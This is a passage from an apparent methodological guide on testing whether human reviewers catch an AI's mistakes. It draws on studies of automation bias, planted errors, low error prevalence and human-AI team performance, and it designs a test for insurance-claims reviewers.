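In more realistic work, people can miss even a very lopsided pattern. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains. The players decide whether blood in a vessel is flowing or has stalled. For the experiment, the researchers simulated an assistant that was right on 75% of the videos and gave each player one of three versions:

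- One version mostly missed stalls. Nine of every ten errors were stalled vessels that it called flowing.
- Another version mostly raised false alarms. Nine of every ten errors were flowing vessels that it called stalled.
- The balanced version made equal numbers of both errors.

Players saw 40 videos with the assistant's advice and learned the correct answer after each one. They then judged 40 more with the advice but no feedback. Afterwards, 72% disagreed or were unsure when asked whether they knew what types of errors the assistant was making. When they had to pick an answer, 62% thought it made equal numbers of errors on flowing and stalled vessels. That share was almost the same for all three versions of the assistant, although the answer was correct only for the balanced one. Of the 33 players who answered this question about an unbalanced version, only 9 named the right type of error.

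Players nonetheless caught more of the errors made by the version that raised false alarms, rejecting 68% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 48% for the version that missed stalls. Before they had an assistant, players recognised 75% of flowing vessels and 57% of stalled ones. They could therefore often see that a vessel the assistant called stalled was flowing, without knowing which errors the assistant tended to make.

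A high catch rate therefore doesn't show that reviewers know where the AI fails, since they may just know the task well enough to judge each case. Knowing where the AI fails matters most where reviewers share its weakness, as with the missed stalls, because they can't count on noticing those errors. A tester should compare the errors reviewers make alone with those the AI makes, and test reviewers' knowledge most thoroughly where the two overlap.

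### Generalising from a few answers

Users of a general-purpose language model can try only a tiny part of what it might do, so they have to guess from a few answers where else it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses and how they affect which tasks people give a model.

The usual way to score a model is on a fixed set of questions. Vafa and colleagues instead weight each question by how often people would choose to give it to that model. If h(x) is the share of the chosen work made up of question x, and t(x) is 1 when the model answers x correctly and 0 when it doesn't, then

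performance in use = the sum of h(x) × t(x) over all questions.

A better model can have a lower score because people choose which questions to give a model based on what they think it can do. In an example from the paper, one model can only do arithmetic. Users realise this and give it only arithmetic questions. A better model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind, and users assume that it can do all mathematics. If they give it equal amounts of all three kinds of question, it gets 67% right, compared with 100% for the weaker model, even though the weaker model does not do better on any question.

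To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then let them revise their estimate after seeing how a model had answered a different question. The survey produced 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no change, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's estimates. This small model also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after seeing a wrong answer (46% of the time) than a right one (32%).

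Some of the inferences people made were reasonable but wrong. After Llama-2 70B correctly tracked which positions players held in a football match after several swaps, people became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question about another player correctly, but it answered incorrectly.

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models. If b is the person's belief that the model will be right, and y is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score for one question is

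yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

The weight α sets how much a wrong answer matters. A user with weight α hands over a question only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so a user who wants to be 99% sure has an α of 99. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | User wants to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
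| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models for the least cautious user and lowest for the most cautious. The researchers conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are costly, because people become overconfident in them.

The evidence for that reversal is weaker than the conclusion suggests. At 99%, almost all the weight falls on the questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly the average chance people gave the model of being wrong on those questions. A score of 0.379 means that they gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right when it was wrong, only slightly more than the roughly 61% they gave Alpaca. The score also doesn't reflect how many wrong answers there were, so GPT-4 could still have caused fewer mistakes in total. The beliefs in this comparison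 were also estimates from the small language model trained on the survey, which predicted what people would think after seeing a single answer.

The finding more useful to a tester is that people expected all of these models to be right, more often than not, on questions the models got wrong. The models are now old, and their ranking is of little use for judging current ones. But an insurer could run the same survey on the model it uses, by showing reviewers one decided claim and asking how likely the AI is to be right on another.

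People's experience with an AI on one task also affects how accurate they expect it to be on the next. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants used the same simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy differed between tasks. Someone whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people revised their estimates in the right direction, but about half as much as probability theory (Bayes' rule) would require.

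Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, since a system that is good at one task may well be good at another. But a reviewer who has watched the AI handle hundreds of storm claims well may be slow to notice that it is bad at theft claims, so the tester should ask about each kind of claim separately.

### What an explanation can reveal about errors

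If users can't learn the error boundary by watching the AI, an interface might try to reveal it by explaining each decision. Chen and colleagues argue that explanations cannot do this alone. Their example of the alien illustrates the conclusion, and the argument behind it goes like this:

1. The explanation comes only from the model, g. For example, it may list the inputs that most influenced the answer.
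2. If the model's answer is hidden, the explanation gives a person information about g and can help them predict the answer.
3. If the answer is visible, the person already knows g(x) for this case. To tell whether it is wrong, they need information about the correct answer, f(x).
4. The model has already given the best answer it can. An explanation drawn from the model therefore adds nothing about f(x) beyond that answer.
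5. A person who knows nothing about the task can't use the explanation to tell right answers from wrong ones, and does best to follow the model every time.

So when people don't already know the correct answers, a person and an AI together can outperform the better of the two alone only if the person brings some knowledge of the task. Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of knowledge that help. People may know whether the model used relevant information, or whether it used that information sensibly. The reviewer of the burst-pipe claim has the second kind, since she knows that day 27 is not too late.

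This knowledge can also mislead. In research on fake hotel reviews, a model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake. The fake reviews were about Chicago hotels, and people inventing a stay tend to name the city but leave out specifics such as the street or neighbourhood. This pattern was real, but people didn't know about it, so a sensible person might reject the model's answer because the word seems irrelevant.

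The fourth step is the weakest for modern language models. It assumes that the model could not use anything in its explanation to improve its own answer. Suppose the insurer's AI writes, "reported on day 27, the limit is 30 days, so the report was late". A reader who has never seen the policy can spot the contradiction, because the explanation contains the facts needed for a better decision. Explanations that show the model's working can therefore reveal some errors to people who know very little about the task, but a fluent and consistent explanation of a wrong decision won't reveal the error to them.

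A reviewer who knows nothing about insurance could use confidence scores to catch errors by rejecting every decision with a low score. This works only if she knows that low scores go with wrong decisions, which somebody can establish only by comparing the AI's decisions with the correct ones. Confidence scores are therefore not an exception, because they help only when combined with knowledge about f that cannot be obtained from the model alone.

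Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people used a person's age and education to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000. A simulated model gave its own prediction and highlighted the feature that had supposedly mattered most. Some participants saw the features labelled only "A" and "B", so they couldn't use what they knew about incomes. They agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names.

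The study's design produced much of that gap. On half of the profiles, the model's prediction went against what most people would expect, such as a low income for someone young with a master's degree. Only people who saw the real names could object to these predictions on that basis. A cleaner comparison used the 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the model's prediction fitted their expectations, they agreed with it 91% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 84% if it highlighted age. Since the predictions were the same, the difference must come from the explanation.

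These results show that people use their own knowledge to judge an explanation, but not that it helps them find errors, because the researchers measured whether people agreed with the model, not whether they were right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not directly validate their theorems. They suggest adding information about f and z to explanations, for instance by reporting the model's accuracy on past cases where the same feature was important.

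### Teaching the failures before work starts

An insurer could give reviewers that information in advance by training them on the AI's past errors, but someone has to find the patterns in those errors first. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers give users written descriptions of how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Other researchers have used algorithms to choose examples or write rules.

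Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tested training by example. Their participants answered questions about passages from Wikipedia and could press a button to let a simulated AI answer instead. The AI was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others. An algorithm picked nine teaching examples. For each one, participants

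- answered the question or handed it to the AI,
- saw the correct answer and the AI's answer,
- looked at two related examples and a list of typical words from that topic, and
- wrote down a lesson about when to rely on the AI.

They then answered 15 new questions without feedback. The AI's answer was hidden, so they had to decide from memory and their written lessons whether to use it.

Even with such a clear error boundary, only 25 of the 50 people in this group wrote accurate lessons, such as "AI is good at music". Others wrote lessons that were too broad or about the wrong thing. The whole group scored 58.2 out of 100 for how closely its answers matched the correct ones, compared with 57.6 for a group without training, but the untrained group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers before deciding.

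People who wrote accurate lessons scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for those who didn't. The training may not have caused that difference, since more attentive people probably wrote better lessons and also gave better answers. The accurate group also made poor use of its lessons. Its members scored 53.4 on the questions they handed to the AI. The AI scored 46.7 on all the questions, so they chose which ones to hand over only slightly better than at random. Someone who followed accurate lessons consistently would have scored close to 100 on the questions they handed over. A test that only asked people to name the AI's weaknesses would have missed this failure.

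In a later study, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave people the rules instead of asking them to work the rules out. They first collected people's answers with and without the AI. Their algorithm then looked for groups of similar cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model described each group, and the algorithm improved the description by searching for counterexamples. In one illustration, the description began as a highway at night in various weather. The algorithm found a picture of a busy city street that resembled this description but lay outside the group, so the language model added that the highway was free of traffic.

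During training, people tried a case from each group, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then read the rule and looked at more examples. They repeated the lessons they had got wrong. On a task of spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs, the training raised accuracy by 5.2% compared with no training. On multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, with GPT-3.5 as the AI, the training had no effect. Showing people the algorithm's advice on when to use the AI, without any training, made them less accurate on those questions.

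The results may differ because GPT-3.5's errors did not follow rules that people could learn and apply. Bansal and colleagues' workers had the same difficulty when Marvin made errors both inside and outside the error group. The rules may also have been wrong. When the researchers planted known groups of errors in three datasets, the groups their algorithm found matched the planted ones only slightly better than chance, scoring between 0.02 and 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Before training anyone, an insurer should therefore check each rule on past claims that the algorithm hasn't seen.

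Training also goes out of date when the AI changes. Bansal and colleagues report from their earlier work that an update can make an AI more accurate and still harm the team's results if it introduces errors on cases where users had learned to trust the old version. Suppose an update stops the insurer's AI from wrongly refusing large claims but makes it refuse valid theft claims. Reviewers who learned to double-check large refusals would now be checking the wrong cases, so the tester would need to test what they know again after each update.

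## Building the test cases and choosing the errors

The tester at the insurer now knows roughly what reviewers believe about the AI and where it goes wrong. To find out whether reviewers catch its errors, the tester needs a set of claims with the AI's decisions, some right and some wrong, and a reliable record of which decisions are wrong.

### Settling the correct answers

Some answers are facts that anyone can look up, such as a report date or an invoice total. Others need expert judgement, such as whether a leak was sudden or gradual. In *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System for Mammography*, two radiologists settled each case by discussion, using pathology results and MRI findings as well as the mammogram. Extra evidence of this kind makes the answer key more reliable than the people who take the test. Discussion alone is riskier, since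 a junior expert may defer to a senior one. Having the experts write down their answers separately first is safer and also shows how often they disagree.

The same radiologists recorded an image as normal if they could find nothing on it, even when the patient had cancer. The insurer needs a similar rule. Accepting a forged invoice shouldn't count as a missed error if only a phone call to the builder would expose it and reviewers can't make that call.

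When experts still disagree after discussion, the tester can leave the claim out of the catch rate or, for payment amounts, accept any answer within an agreed range. Leaving out every disputed claim makes the test easier than the job, so the tester should report how many claims were disputed.

Even a few mistakes in the answer key can distort the results. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) accepted datasets only if at least 90% of the labels were accurate. That standard is reasonable for thousands of items but would be too loose for 50 claims. Suppose the tester believes that 10 decisions are wrong and 40 are right, and is mistaken about a tenth of each. A perfect reviewer would accept one of the supposed errors and reject four of the supposedly right decisions, and so would be scored as having a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate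 of 10%.

A few bad test items can distort the results. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), twelve language models judged whether pieces of chip-design code were correct. An audit found that 6 of the 120 supposedly faulty designs were fine and had failed an automatic test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of all the bugs the models had apparently missed. A tester should therefore recheck any item that most reviewers get "wrong", and ideally some of the others, because correcting only the apparent mistakes can raise scores but never lower them.

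Cases where the AI is right need to be chosen as carefully as the errors. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took records of AI agents working with patient files and removed a required laboratory check from 38 of them. The benchmark's own grader still passed all 38. Ghafouri had used a stricter checker to choose the correct records. An insurer should likewise not count a payment as right if the AI skipped a compulsory fraud check.

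### Natural errors or planted ones

Natural errors, which the AI makes by itself, are the ones reviewers will face at work, but collecting them takes a lot of expert time. If the AI is wrong on 1% of claims, experts have to check its decisions on about 1,000 claims to find ten errors, and those ten may all be of the same kind.

Planting errors lets testers control which errors people see. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs? (2026)* compared six ways of laying out an AI's reasoning. Natural errors would have been hard to keep the same across layouts, so the researchers put one error into each faulty piece of reasoning and checked it by hand. Participants had to point to the error and identify its type, which meant they got no credit for rejecting a wrong output for the wrong reason.

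Natural errors that people have already caught are typically easier to spot, according to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). An insurer that reuses errors its reviewers caught in the past to save money may therefore end up with an easier test. The study included a set of faulty ChatGPT code that a person had already marked down, and a harder set of planted bugs. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to add these subtle bugs, and the researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

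Mahmud found the opposite. On the same 42 designs, the 12 AI models acting as reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Each planted bug changed a single operator, whereas a language model had written the real ones into code that was meant to look right. A simulator had identified the real bugs, so hard-to-see bugs were not left out. The gap may be different for human reviewers. The two results are compatible because planted errors can be easier or harder to catch than natural ones, depending on how the tester finds the natural errors and how much work goes into the planted ones.

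Planted errors also need a plausible reason. If the tester changes "pay" to "refuse" but leaves the reason as "the policy covers burst pipes", reviewers will notice the clumsy edit. When Ghafouri changed a drug dose, the final answer changed to match. The insurer could ask the AI to justify the wrong decision, then pick a reason that reads like its usual ones. Ghafouri also made 60 harmless edits, such as adding a zero to the end of a decimal. A reviewer who rejects one of these is reacting to odd-looking text rather than a mistake.

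*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work? (2026)* presents a benchmark of 100 errors planted in research papers. Its main stated limitation is that nobody knows how well these errors represent natural ones. It suggests estimating the natural mix by dividing the number of errors found of each kind by the share of that kind that reviewers catch. Suppose the insurer's reviewers found eight date errors and four overlooked exclusions last month, and in tests they catch 80% of planted date errors and 20% of planted exclusion errors. The actual totals would be about 10 date errors and 20 overlooked exclusions, so overlooked exclusions would be more common even though reviewers found fewer of them. The estimate depends on planted and natural errors being equally easy to catch, which Mahmud's results give reason to doubt.

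### Kind, severity and visibility

The tester can start from a count of the AI's past mistakes when deciding which kinds of error to include. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* sorted 126 errors, most of them by AI tools, in background checks on people ordering synthetic DNA. About 40% came from applying a criterion wrongly, 26% from failing to find a fact, 21% from leaving out an answer and 11% from ambiguous cases. Claims handling also involves applying written rules to documents, so these shares are a fair starting point until the insurer has counted its own AI's errors.

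How severe an error is and how difficult it is to notice are separate. Ghafouri graded errors by the harm they could do and put a tenfold overdose at the highest level, but such an error may also be easy to notice. *Auditing AI peer reviewers (2026)* used "severity" to mean how blatant an error was, and planted mathematical, numerical, citation and general errors at three levels from subtle to blatant. The levels were not comparable between types, so a "subtle" citation error could be much easier to find than a "subtle" mathematical one. The insurer can measure difficulty directly by having a few reviewers decide the same claims without the AI.

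Some errors are more visible than others. In *Looks Fine to Me (2026)*, 36 people worked on programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct results, visible failures or silent defects. When they missed the silent defects, they were often highly confident. A test with only crashes and obvious nonsense would not have revealed this problem.

Tests should include omissions as a separate kind of error. An AI can skip a step without changing its answer, as in Ghafouri's missing laboratory checks, and people who see only the answer can't tell. An AI can also fail to raise an alarm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. For cancers the AI missed, the typical reader's detection rate was 39% with the AI and 71% without it. Readers may have taken the absence of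 a mark to mean that the image was clear.

The direction of an error can matter too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, education experts corrected marks that the researchers had deliberately made too harsh or too lenient. When the mark was too harsh, the experts' corrections were 22% further from the right mark if they believed an AI, rather than a person, had given it. When it was too lenient, there was no detectable difference. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* found no effect of direction in a simulated medical task, but the participants were not medical experts and may not have cared which way the AI was wrong. Claims reviewers probably do care, so the test should include both wrongful refusals and wrongful payments.

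Claims reported between day 29 and day 31 show whether reviewers apply the 30-day limit exactly. The AI must get some of these right, because otherwise reviewers can score well by rejecting every decision close to the deadline.

### How many of the decisions should be wrong

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search tasks, such as looking for a dangerous object in an X-ray of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed.

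*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one (their criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher on average), but their sensitivity hardly changed. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true average may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest shifts and the researchers could use fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

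An invented example shows how such a shift could affect a claims test. The reviewer's sensitivity (d') stays at 2, and only her criterion changes. The last two columns apply each pair of rates to 1,000 real claims, of which the AI gets 10 wrong.

| Reviewer's criterion | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | Right decisions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, after a test with 30% errors | 84% | 16% | 8 | 158 |
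| High, after months of work with 1% errors | 50% | 2% | 5 | 23 |

An insurer relying on the test would expect her to catch 84% of errors, but she would catch only half. Her higher criterion is partly sensible, because with the lower one about 95% of her rejections would be wrong.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a similar effect using mammograms from real screening. The study selected 758 women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. The original radiologists, for whom cancer was rare, had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and cleared 98% of the healthy ones. When new radiologists read the selected set without AI, they recalled 81% of the women with cancer and cleared only 67% of the healthy ones. Nobody had told them the share of cancers, but the researchers think they gradually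 noticed it.

A change of criterion can't be the whole explanation, because the original radiologists were also better at distinguishing cancers from healthy images (their figures give a d' of about 2.4, against 1.3 for the new radiologists). The original radiologists had access to the women's medical history, which the new ones lacked.

It is less certain that the prevalence effect carries over to reading claims. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such effect even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy. But in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, which is at least as likely during a long afternoon of reading claims. A reviewer can also stop opening the documents. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model as the reviewer.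 The model made fewer checks when told that errors were rarer, and at an error rate of 2% it checked nothing in three out of four cases. This isn't evidence about people, but an insurer could easily record how often its own reviewers open the documents.

Testing at the real error rate is rarely practical, since each reviewer would have to check 1,000 claims to encounter ten errors. The tester can raise the error rate, report it beside the catch rate, and give some reviewers a longer session with fewer errors to see how far the catch rate falls. Telling reviewers after each claim whether they were right is a bad idea, because Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in studies that gave feedback after every trial. The tester can also plant occasional errors in live work, but this needs safeguards for customers.

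### When the errors all point one way

Two tests with the same error rate can give very different results if the errors are distributed differently. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide from lists of symptoms whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. They judged 60 cases with each of two models. The researchers trained one model on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases, which is called class imbalance. For each model, they chose 30 cases where its advice was right and 30 where it was wrong.

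When people were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 55% of the time with the balanced model and 12% with the unbalanced one. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 58% of the time with the balanced model and 75% with the unbalanced one. So people were better at resisting the unbalanced model's bad advice, but they also ignored most of its good advice.

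The study also looked for base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Participants had read that dengue was very rare in Europe, but with the unbalanced model they chose dengue more often as the session went on, even in the answers they gave before seeing the advice. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plan, so the result needs to be replicated.

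Part of these results has a simpler explanation. The unbalanced set over-represented dengue, so people who believed what they had read about dengue being rare had good reason to reject the AI's dengue diagnoses, including the correct ones. The scoring counted these rejections as underreliance. The insurer would make the same mistake if it told reviewers that fraud was very rare and then filled the test with fraudulent claims.

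### The order of the cases

If an AI's early suggestions are correct, people may come to trust it and then miss its later errors. The best-known test that starts with correct suggestions is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

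| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column shows the radiologists' accuracy with correct suggestions, not their normal accuracy. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with reading without AI. If the inexperienced group would have rated 50% correctly on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by the same amount. If they would have rated 75% correctly, wrong suggestions caused nearly the whole drop. The study shows that suggestions strongly influenced radiologists at every level of experience, but not how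 much the wrong ones lowered their accuracy compared with reading without AI.

The study also can't show how the ten correct suggestions affected the radiologists, because all of them saw those suggestions first. An effect is plausible, since von Felten and colleagues cite earlier research in which good first impressions of an AI led to more overreliance. A tester could measure the effect by showing half the participants an early error.

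The order of the cases also matters because reviewers can speed up as a test goes on. A chart in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a statement from the society that published the study, shows average reading times falling over the course of the experiment. If all the errors come late, it is hard to tell whether reviewers missed them because they were difficult to catch or because the reviewers were rushing. The simplest remedy is to give each reviewer the cases in a different random order.

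### Who takes part and what they are told

Test participants should be the people who will do the job, at every level of experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* shows why by comparing readings with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of a set of harmless scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. Each group made only 30 such readings per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

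People with general training in AI can be included in these tests, because errors in AI advice can still mislead them. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received advice without deliberate errors.

Participants need to know that the AI can be wrong, but not how often or where. In *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings in the interpretation of breast ultrasound*, the researchers told readers that the set contained extra cancers without saying how many. This is a good compromise because it is honest and reveals little. All participants should get the same wording, because a warning can change how people treat the AI's advice.

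If the tester misleads participants, they should be told the truth afterwards. Von Felten and colleagues told participants that a company was testing two screening tools. At the end, they explained the real purpose and gave everyone a second chance to withdraw consent. They also paid all participants the accuracy bonus, whatever their score. For claims reviewers, the debriefing should go through each planted error so that nobody takes a false rule from the test back to work.

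### A case plan for the claims test

In the invented example, each reviewer sees 50 decisions, 10 of them wrong. The mix of error types roughly follows the shares found in the DNA-customer checks, without the ambiguous cases. Easy errors are obvious from the claim summary, medium ones require comparing two pieces of information, and hard ones depend on a fine detail or something missing. The file contains everything a reviewer needs.

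| Kind of error | What the AI does | Difficulty | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule misapplied | Refuses a £9,500 fire claim from day 22 as late | Easy | Natural |
| Rule misapplied | Refuses the £8,000 burst-pipe claim from day 27 as late | Medium | Natural |
| Rule misapplied | Pays a £2,000 storm claim from day 33 | Medium | Natural |
| Rule misapplied | Pays a £4,000 storm claim from day 31 | Hard | Natural |
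| Fact overlooked | Refuses a theft claim for lack of a police report that is in the file | Easy | Natural |
| Fact overlooked | Pays for a laptop that the insurer replaced in March | Medium | Planted |
| Fact overlooked | Pays for a "sudden" leak that the plumber's report puts down to slow wear | Hard | Planted |
| Item left out | Pays in full without subtracting the customer's £250 share | Medium | Natural |
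| Item left out | Pays for two of three damaged rooms | Hard | Planted |
| Wrong figure | Pays £800 on an £8,000 invoice | Easy | Planted |

Five of these errors cost the customer money and five cost the insurer money. The other 40 decisions are right:

- 18 are routine claims.
- 8 are claims close to the deadline, such as a £5,000 claim from day 29 that the AI pays.
- 4 have a harmless oddity, such as a clumsily worded reason.
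- 10 are claims on which other reviewers see a wrong decision.

For that last group, the tester prepares two versions of the test. Half the reviewers see the ten errors in the table, and the other half see the same claims decided correctly, plus ten comparable errors on other claims. No reviewer sees the same claim twice. By comparing the two halves, the tester can check whether reviewers reject a decision because it is wrong or because the claim looks suspicious.

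The first five decisions are routine and correct, and the other 45 appear in a different random order for each reviewer. Before they start, reviewers read: "The AI makes some mistakes. We chose these claims for a test, so mistakes may be more or less common than in your usual work." They get no feedback until the end. A few reviewers later return to review 200 new claims with four errors, which shows how much the catch rate falls when the error rate drops from 20% to 2%.

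## Choosing what to compare the interface with

Suppose the insurer is deciding whether to adopt a new screen for its reviewers. A catch rate means little without a comparison, so the tester needs results on the same claims under several conditions. Each condition helps answer a different question. The numbers in the last column are invented.

| Condition | Question it answers | Correct decisions out of 100 |
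|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone, without the AI | Does the AI help reviewers or mislead them? | 70 |
| AI alone, without a reviewer | Does the review improve on the AI's decisions? | 90 |
| Reviewer with the present screen | What does the insurer get if it changes nothing? | 80 |
| Reviewer with the new screen | What does it get if it adopts the new design? | 84 |

Reviewers decide 4 more claims correctly with the new screen than with the present one, and 14 more than they do alone. But the insurer would get 90 of the 100 claims right by sending out the AI's decisions unreviewed. With the new screen, reviewers correct 4 of the AI's 10 errors but also replace 10 of its correct decisions with wrong ones, which leaves 84 correct.

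The AI-alone condition takes little work, since the tester only has to check the AI's decisions against the answer key. Without it, a disappointing result is hard to interpret. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. Useful information was therefore available, but the physicians did not benefit from it.

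In a test with planted errors, however, the tester decides how often the AI is wrong and so decides its score. Let e be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, r the repair rate, and s the share of correct decisions that reviewers turn into wrong ones. Reviewing gives more correct decisions than the AI alone when

e × r > (1 − e) × s.

Suppose a reviewer repairs 40% of the claims the AI gets wrong (r = 40%) and spoils 2% of those it gets right (s = 2%). In a test of 1,000 claims where the AI gets 200 wrong, she repairs 80 and spoils 16, leaving far fewer errors than the AI made. In daily work, where the AI gets 10 in 1,000 wrong, she repairs 4 and spoils about 20, so she adds more errors than she removes. She reduces errors overall only when the AI is wrong on more than about 5% of claims. Her rates will probably also change when errors become rarer, so the tester should repeat this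 comparison at the real error rate, using her rates from the longer session with few errors.

### How often combinations beat the better party

People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone in real experiments too. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

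People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So on average, these experiments found no complementarity.

When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same screen for several tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI on pictures of birds.

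The results behind these averages vary widely, so an insurer can't use the averages to predict how well its own screen will work. The studies also end in June 2023, and most of the AI systems in them were not generative. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect, which might suggest that the losses were shrinking.

More recent evidence makes that less likely. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same three researchers, repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few experiments measured the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked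 just 30 papers at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that most experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis, only 10 had conditions in which participants were told the correct answers. When participants got both explanations and this feedback, the human and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.30, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse (g = −0.31). None of the studies varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

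This is a good objection to the claim that people and AI can't work well together, but it is less reassuring for the insurer. Claims reviewers seldom find out whether a decision was right, so the experiments without feedback are more like their job.

### Whether the better party is the right bar

An insurer that is free to drop human review should ask whether reviewers improve on the AI's decisions. If the law requires a human overseer, the insurer can't use the AI alone and can only choose between interfaces. For such cases, Vaccaro and colleagues accept comparing a person using the AI with a person working alone. They also note that people may be worth keeping even when the AI is more accurate on average, if they prevent rare but serious errors.

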